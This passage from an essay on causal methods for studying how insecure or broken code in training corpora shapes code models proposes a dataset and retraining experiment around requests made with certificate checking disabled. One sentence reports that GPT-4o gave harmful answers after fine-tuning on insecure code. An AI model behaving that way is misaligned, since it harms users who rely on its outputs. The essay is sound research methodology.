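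The closest existing experiment on code, described by He, Zhang and colleagues, instead removed all files that fail to compile from the pretraining data. The architecture, training settings, number of tokens and all other data stayed the same. Models trained without the broken code wrote correct programs more often than models trained with it. Keeping the number of tokens constant avoids one of the problems in Improta and colleagues' comparison. But code that doesn't compile is unusually easy to find, and the result may not apply to bugs in code that compiles and runs.

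### Choosing a corpus and changing one

An easier alternative is to find existing corpora that contain different amounts of a defect and train a model on each. Siddiq and colleagues' study of ten models and three datasets was of this kind. Such a study is observational even though it involves training new models, because the researchers choose corpora that already differ instead of changing the amount of the defect themselves. Its results can be badly misleading.

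Suppose that half of all corpora consist of systems code and half of tutorials. Systems code is harder to learn, so models trained on it write more faulty programs. In both kinds of corpus, having many unsafe function calls adds four percentage points to a model's failure rate.

| | Few unsafe calls | Many unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|
| Systems code | 20% | 24% |
| Tutorials | 10% | 14% |

Suppose also that 80% of tutorials have many unsafe calls, but only 20% of systems code does. Of the corpora with few unsafe calls, 80% are then systems code, and the average failure rate for models trained on them is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. For corpora with many unsafe calls, it is 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 14% = 16%. Unsafe calls seem to reduce failures by two points. If the researcher instead takes every corpus and sets the number of unsafe calls, the averages are 15% and 19%, which gives the true increase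 of four. The formulas differ in one term:

Selecting: P(failure | few) = Σₖ P(failure | few, kind k) × P(kind k | few)

Imposing: P(failure | do(few)) = Σₖ P(failure | few, kind k) × P(kind k)

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that this reversal can happen in real training runs. They trained models on artificial languages, each generated by a probabilistic automaton, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities for writing a symbol and moving to another state. Because they knew the exact rules of each language, they could measure precisely how well a model had learned any part of it.

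They wanted to know how many examples of a given symbol a model needs. In the selecting version, they sampled hundreds of automata, generated a corpus from each, counted the symbol and compared the count with the model's error. In the imposing version, they altered the sampling so that a corpus from a given automaton contained the symbol exactly as many times as they chose. Sampling normally until such a corpus appeared would usually be impractical, because its probability falls exponentially as the chosen count moves away from the typical count.

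With imposed counts, the error fell as the symbol became more common. In the selected corpora, it rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then began to fall. The automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn for other reasons, so a researcher with only the selected corpora might have concluded that adding examples makes a model worse.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used very small models, and languages in which every symbol can be counted exactly. They point out that natural language would need approximate labels. Bugs would too. But their warning applies even more to public code, where defects vary with a project's age, purpose, language and authors, and nobody knows the rules that generated the code.

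### What else changes with the code

Changing one property of a corpus can also change others. One of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' languages has two types of strings with different average lengths, so making one type more common also changes the overall average length. Similarly, removing unsafe database queries from a corpus removes some of its database code. Adding other code in its place keeps the corpus the same size but changes the mix of topics. Replacing each unsafe query with a repaired version changes the corpus least, but someone has to write the repairs and check that they work.

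Many experiments on code change several things at once. He, Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which a combined redesign of the training data improved every model tested. When the researchers made two of the corrections separately, the results varied and the overall changes were not statistically significant. The combined improvement may satisfy a developer, but it narrows the cause of a failure only to the set of things that were changed.

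The result can also depend on how long the model trains. In another study that He, Zhang and colleagues cite, removing long files improved performance on short tasks when computing power was limited, but the benefit disappeared with more training. A change that helps in an experiment with a fraction of the normal training may therefore not help the finished model.

These experiments are expensive to run in pretraining. Improta and colleagues could have repeated theirs in a few weeks, but few university groups can pretrain many models with 8 billion parameters. Hubble reduces this problem for studying individual texts, because each run contains many randomly assigned texts. It is less useful for studying a habit that spreads through the whole model, because it includes only one model with inserted texts and one without for each combination of model size and corpus.

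The cost also restricts researchers to small models, in which some failures may not occur. Hubble's largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, none of the models that small became significantly more harmful after training on insecure code. If they had tested only models of that size, they would have missed the harmful answers that GPT-4o gives after such training.

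## What the cases have in common and what a dataset for finding causes must record

Each case so far depends on comparing units that received a treatment with units that received less of it or none. The table shows where each comparison came from.

| Case | Unit | Treatment | Outcome | Source of contrast | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages on GitHub | A project's files in one language | The language | Commits labelled as fixes | Developers' choices | Differences in users, programmers and purpose |
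| Design of classes | A class | A high score on a design metric | Faults | Differences between classes | Size, as confounder or mediator |
| Travis CI | A project | Adopting the service | Merges, pull requests, issues | The project's own past | Other changes at the same time |
| Cursor | A project in one month | Adopting the editor | Warnings, complexity | Adoption dates and matched projects | Adoption just before a burst of work |
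| Copilot | A package | Support for its language | Commits | GitHub's choice of languages | One decision per language |
| Known bugs in The Stack v2 | A bug and its fix | Which version is in the corpus | Which version the model favours | Differences in exposure | How natural the bug looks |
| Nine models writing C | A model | Training on public code | Vulnerable programs | None | No unexposed model |
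| Training order | A text | Training on it | Its log-probability | A random shuffle | Copies elsewhere in the corpus |
| Vocabulary limit | A subword | Having its own token | Its log-probability | An arbitrary cut-off | Results apply only near the cut-off |
| Cleaned fine-tuning data | A fine-tuned model | Removing flagged functions | Flagged output | The researchers' own change | One run of each kind |
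| Random copies in pretraining | An inserted text | Number of copies | Memorization | A random draw | Little evidence about general habits |

SZZ and training data attribution are not in the table because they produce suspects, not contrasts.

The main threat to a causal conclusion depends largely on who or what assigned the treatment, and assignment by random draw is safer than assignment by developers' choices. But the studies with the cleanest comparisons tend to be about narrow questions, such as what one text adds to a model.

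The number of rows in a dataset can also mislead, as in the Copilot and fine-tuning studies. To judge how much evidence they have, researchers should count the separate decisions or random draws that assigned the treatment.

### What carries over to models

Checking labels by hand is as necessary for models as for repositories. Researchers should check a sample from each group they compare. With models, they must check the labels for both the code in the corpus and the code the model writes.

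Causal graphs also carry over, and it is still best to draw them before looking at the data, because corpora come with a lot of metadata and analysts may be tempted to adjust for all of it, including any mediators.

Sensitivity analysis uses the same formula as before. The hidden variable might be how natural an insecure line looks, and programmers could rate a few hundred lines to show how much the groups plausibly differ on it.

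Cut-offs are probably more useful for corpora than for software projects. Each team decides when to adopt a tool, so there is rarely an arbitrary limit to exploit. The software that builds a corpus applies many exact limits, usually to files that predate them.

Other methods don't transfer to models because the parts of a model have no authors or histories of their own. In software, researchers can compare a module with its earlier versions or adjust for its programmer's skill, but in a model every training file adjusts the same parameters. Saved checkpoints record only the history of the whole model. Many models also share a corpus, and because of spillover, an untreated file in that corpus doesn't reliably show what would happen without the treated files. Researchers can choose units large enough to contain most of the spillover, though better measurement won't remove it.

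### A plan fixed before the data

*Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (Schulte, Fraser and Herbold, 2026) is a plan for a study, published before the study was carried out. The study is designed to test whether code coverage, the share of lines that automatic tests run, prevents bugs. Committing to a plan makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the most attractive result.

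They drew the causal graph first and gave a reason for each arrow and for some of the missing ones. For example, they assumed that a developer's experience affects coverage only through the complexity of the change and the review it receives. They then chose measurable variables for each part of the graph.

The graph implies two alternative sets of variables to hold constant. Both include the complexity and type of the change, the project's language and the number of errors from continuous integration (CI). One also includes the thoroughness of the review, and the other includes whether anyone discussed coverage. If the graph is right, holding either set constant removes the confounding, so Schulte and colleagues will compare the two estimates.

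They found 538 JavaScript and TypeScript projects with at least 10,000 commits, 10 contributors and 100 stars, and will draw 20 of them at random. The sample is small because they expect to spend one to three working days per project getting old versions to run. In a trial on the editor Visual Studio Code, they obtained coverage data for 95% of 3,000 randomly chosen commits. They will replace any project whose old versions are impractical to run, so the sample will favour projects that are easy to build.

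The analysis weights commits so that those with high and low coverage resemble each other on the chosen variables. It then estimates the probability of a bug at every level of coverage, because going from 20% to 40% might help more than going from 80% to 100%. Comparing these estimates with those from an unadjusted regression will show how much the confounders mattered.

The plan has weaknesses. Schulte and colleagues identify bugs with a version of SZZ, whose errors they acknowledge, and they do not plan a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders. They will also choose the exact type of regression after exploring the data. Their treatment of CI errors as a confounder may be a more serious problem. A test often catches a bug by causing a CI error, and the developer then fixes the bug before merging the change. CI errors would then be partly a mediator, and holding them constant would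 hide some of the benefit of testing. Comparing the two sets of variables would not reveal this, because both include CI errors. But since the graph is public, critics can raise the objection before anyone spends weeks collecting data.

### A dataset for one failure

The rest of this section is a proposal drawn from the cases above, and no one has carried it out. It concerns a model that writes web requests with certificate checking switched off.

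When a program opens a secure connection, it normally checks the server's certificate, a signed file that proves the server's identity. Without this check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the server and read passwords. In Python's requests library, a programmer can turn the check off by adding `verify=False`, often to silence an error from a test server. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) includes this mistake in a collection of vulnerable and safe code, and the fix is to delete the setting. Faulty checking is also common in finished software. *Okara* (2026) extracted 7,375 vulnerable snippets from 3,944 Android apps, and many of them accepted any certificate.

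The unit should be a programming interface, meaning one way for programs to make these requests, such as Python's requests library or Go's standard web client. A single file is too small, as the thousand unsafe files showed. Interfaces differ in how often programmers use them insecurely, and most spillover between files that use the same interface stays within the unit. Some interfaces share a spelling, as requests and httpx do with `verify=False`, so researchers should treat them as one unit.

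| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Secure and insecure uses after removing duplicates | To measure exposure |
| The interface's default setting | Some interfaces do not check certificates unless told to |
| The date of each use, and of any repair | To place it before or after the corpus snapshot |
| The kind of project and file | Tests and tutorials may switch checking off more often |
| Stars and forks at the time of the crawl | To adjust for popularity |
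| Whether each file passed each filter, with its score | To find files just inside and outside the corpus |

Secure uses are hard to count because secure calls to `requests` usually omit the setting. Suppose a corpus has 9,400 calls without the setting, 100 with `verify=True` and 500 with `verify=False`. The insecure share is 5%, but someone who searched only for the word "verify" would get 83%. Researchers therefore need software that finds every call and works out its setting. They also need a "cannot tell" category for settings that come from elsewhere in the program, and a hand-checked sample for each interface.

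The dataset could record file types as Chopra did, using folder and file names to separate a project's own source code from tests, documentation, generated files and code copied from other projects.

The main worry is that some interfaces cause more trouble with certificates than others:

insecure code in the corpus ← trouble with certificates → forum advice → model writes insecure requests

If an interface often produces certificate errors, programmers will turn off certificate checking more often, and forums will contain more advice to do so. The model may learn the habit from this advice rather than from the code. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on millions of Stack Overflow questions as well as on source files, so the dataset should count insecure advice as well as insecure code.

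Researchers would measure the outcome by giving the model a fixed set of prompts for each interface and sampling many answers to each prompt. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses suitable prompts, such as a function's name and a one-line request for the settings to connect to a bank. Researchers in the proposed study would then run each generated program against a test server with an invalid certificate and record whether it connects. This test avoids a weakness of the fine-tuning experiment, which used the same checker for the corpus and the output.

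Many prompts with a few answers each are better than a few prompts with many answers. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, then 40 prompts with 25 answers each give about as much information as 172 independent answers, while 200 prompts with five answers each give about as much as 556.

### Contrasts from building the corpus

Comparing interfaces with more and less insecure code would still be observational. The steps that turn repositories into a corpus offer better comparisons, though each could be flawed.

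The Stack v2 uses a snapshot from September 2023, so it should contain the safe version of a project that removed an insecure call just before then, and the insecure version of a project that removed one just after. Researchers could therefore compare interfaces whose users removed insecure calls in the months before the snapshot with those whose users did so in the months after. But Software Heritage's crawler visits projects at different times, so the real cut-off for each project is the crawler's last visit before the snapshot. If the crawler visits popular projects more often, popularity becomes a confounder again. Old copies of the code in other projects would also weaken the contrast.

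**Licence filter.** The Stack v2 leaves out copyleft code, whose licence requires modified versions to carry the same licence, so an interface that is common in copyleft projects loses more of its uses. This contrast is weak by itself because different kinds of project tend to choose different licences. Mistakes in applying the filter may be more useful. *The Stack v3*, from Hugging Face, relies on software that looks for licences only in files with names like LICENSE or README, so a copyleft project that keeps its licence elsewhere can pass as unlicensed and stay in the corpus. But the project's owners may also be careless about security, which would spoil the comparison. *The Stack* (2022) reports that its developers mistakenly counted some copyleft licences as permissive. The affected files made up less than 0.5% of the Python code, and the corrected version also added programming languages,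 so comparing the two versions would reveal little.

**Duplicate threshold.** The Stack v3 groups files as near-duplicates if their estimated overlap is at least 0.7. The estimate comes from 256 hash values, so for a true overlap of 0.7 its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 256) ≈ 0.03

When the similarity of two files is close to the threshold, arbitrary details of the hashing decide whether the model trains on one file or both. This choice is nearly random, but the software also groups two files if a chain of similar files connects them. Widely copied code is more likely to have such a chain, so researchers should use only pairs without one. Training on the second file will also have a tiny effect unless an interface is so rare that a few dozen files make up most of its uses.

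A bug in The Stack v2 may provide a larger contrast. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the bug removed more files from the dataset than the developers intended. If someone published the list of wrongly removed files, researchers could compare them with similar files that stayed in. They would first need to know whether the bug affected some kinds of file more than others.

Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories at the request of 91 users and organisations. The removal took out only 22,066 files, equivalent to about 0.004% of the largest model's source files, so opt-outs could provide a useful contrast only for an interface whose own developers opted out. People who opt out may also write different code from those who don't. Not every contributor can opt out, because only someone with authority over an organisation's repositories can remove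 them, as a NixOS contributor complained in the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. The opt-out deadline is also uncertain: Lozhkov and colleagues give it as 20 November 2023, but the version log in BigCode's *The Stack v2* gives 20 October for the version that StarCoder2 trained on.

Quality scores from a classifier may give the best cut-off. *IMU-1* (2026) kept Python files that scored above 3.75 for educational quality in the first stage of training, and above 4.1 in the second. Hardly any programmers would have written code to reach a score of 3.75, so files scoring 3.74 and 3.76 should be very similar. Researchers would need the scores of the rejected files, and would have to check that the same code did not enter the corpus by another route. That could easily happen in *daVinci-LLM*, which applied the ten-star limit to its own crawl but also added an existing collection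 of GitHub code.

The dataset also needs a comparison that should show no effect. For each interface, researchers could count insecure uses in code that never entered the corpus, such as copyleft files from the same years. Those files cannot have affected the model, so if they predict its failures as well as the code in the corpus does, some other feature of the interface is probably responsible. A weak association would not be alarming, because errors in measuring the real exposure could produce one. Code written after the model's release would be a worse choice, since the model may have written some of it.

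### What open releases record

Most developers do not publish enough for such a study. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements for pretraining. The 14 releases they classed as open-source met 16 requirements on average, and the 27 with only open weights (published parameters) met five. All 14 open-source releases, and none of the others, provided enough information to replicate the data. Disclosure is not clearly improving. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six.

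The full version of The Stack v3 comes closest to the necessary record of a corpus, but it lacks some important items:

| Record | What The Stack v3 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code and its source | File contents, project and commit | Earlier and later versions |
| Dates | A time for each file | When someone wrote the line |
| Popularity | Stars and forks at the crawl | How they changed over time |
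| Duplicates | All copies, with group numbers | Only the overlap scores, which researchers can recompute |
| Quality filters | Files from before filtering | Text of binary files and files over 5 MB |
| Licence filter | Permissive and unlicensed files | Copyleft files |

The file times may be especially misleading. Hugging Face downloaded each project as an archive, and Git normally stamps every file in an archive with the time of the latest commit, so a ten-year-old line could seem to date from last week. To find the real date, researchers would have to look up the file's history on GitHub.

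They also need a model whose training they can follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the training data, the larger pool it was selected from and all intermediate checkpoints. Software released with the earlier *OLMo* (2024) can show what data that model trained on at each step. *SwaFlow* (2026) provides the data order and 386 saved training states for models trained on Olmo 3's pretraining data. However, these are flow models, which turn random noise into text instead of predicting one token after another, so they may learn habits differently.

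Other releases would partly help. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists the exact version and licence of every training dataset and includes major checkpoints. *Common Corpus* (2025) contains 283 billion tokens of code from the first two versions of The Stack and links each of these items to its original on GitHub.

Olmo 3 seems the best starting point. Its developers trained it on code from an educational subset of The Stack v2, so the records in The Stack v3 describe a later snapshot than the one used for training. Researchers would have to match files between the two versions by content and collect the copyleft code themselves. No public list of opted-out repositories seems to exist, and publishing one might defeat the purpose of opting out.

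### The retraining run

Even if several contrasts agreed, the final test would be to change the corpus and retrain the model. The edit is unusually simple in this case, because deleting `verify=False` leaves the rest of the file intact. Interfaces that do not check certificates by default would need an added line instead.

Researchers could randomly split the interfaces into two halves and train models on four versions of the corpus. The invented results below show the share of insecure requests for each half.

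| Insecure uses repaired | First half of interfaces | Second half of interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| First half only | 9% | 17% |
| Second half only | 17% | 9% |
| All | 6% | 6% |

Repairing everything lowers the rate by 14 percentage points, which is the total effect of the insecure code. Comparing the two halves within the second row gives a difference of only 8 points because of spillover between them. Repairing the first half also lowered the second half's rate by 3 points, and the unrepaired second half kept the first half's rate 3 points above the 6% reached when everything is repaired. That remaining 6% must come from something else, such as forum advice or the prompts. Before the runs, the researchers should publish the drop predicted by their observational contrasts, so that the experiment can show whether the prediction is wrong.

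Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. They also released a sample of 150 billion tokens for smaller experiments. If cost rises in proportion to both parameters and tokens, pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on that sample would cost about $12,000. Three runs on each of the four corpora would cost roughly $140,000.

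A model trained on so little data may write too few working programs to test. Researchers could instead start from a late checkpoint of the larger model and repeat only its mid-training, a later stage of 100 billion tokens, with repaired code. Each run would cost at most $37,000 by Ettinger and colleagues' figures. If the insecure requests became rarer, the code in that stage would be part of the cause. If they did not, the model might have learned to produce them from the earlier 5.5 trillion tokens, and the researchers would need to repeat the pretraining to find out.
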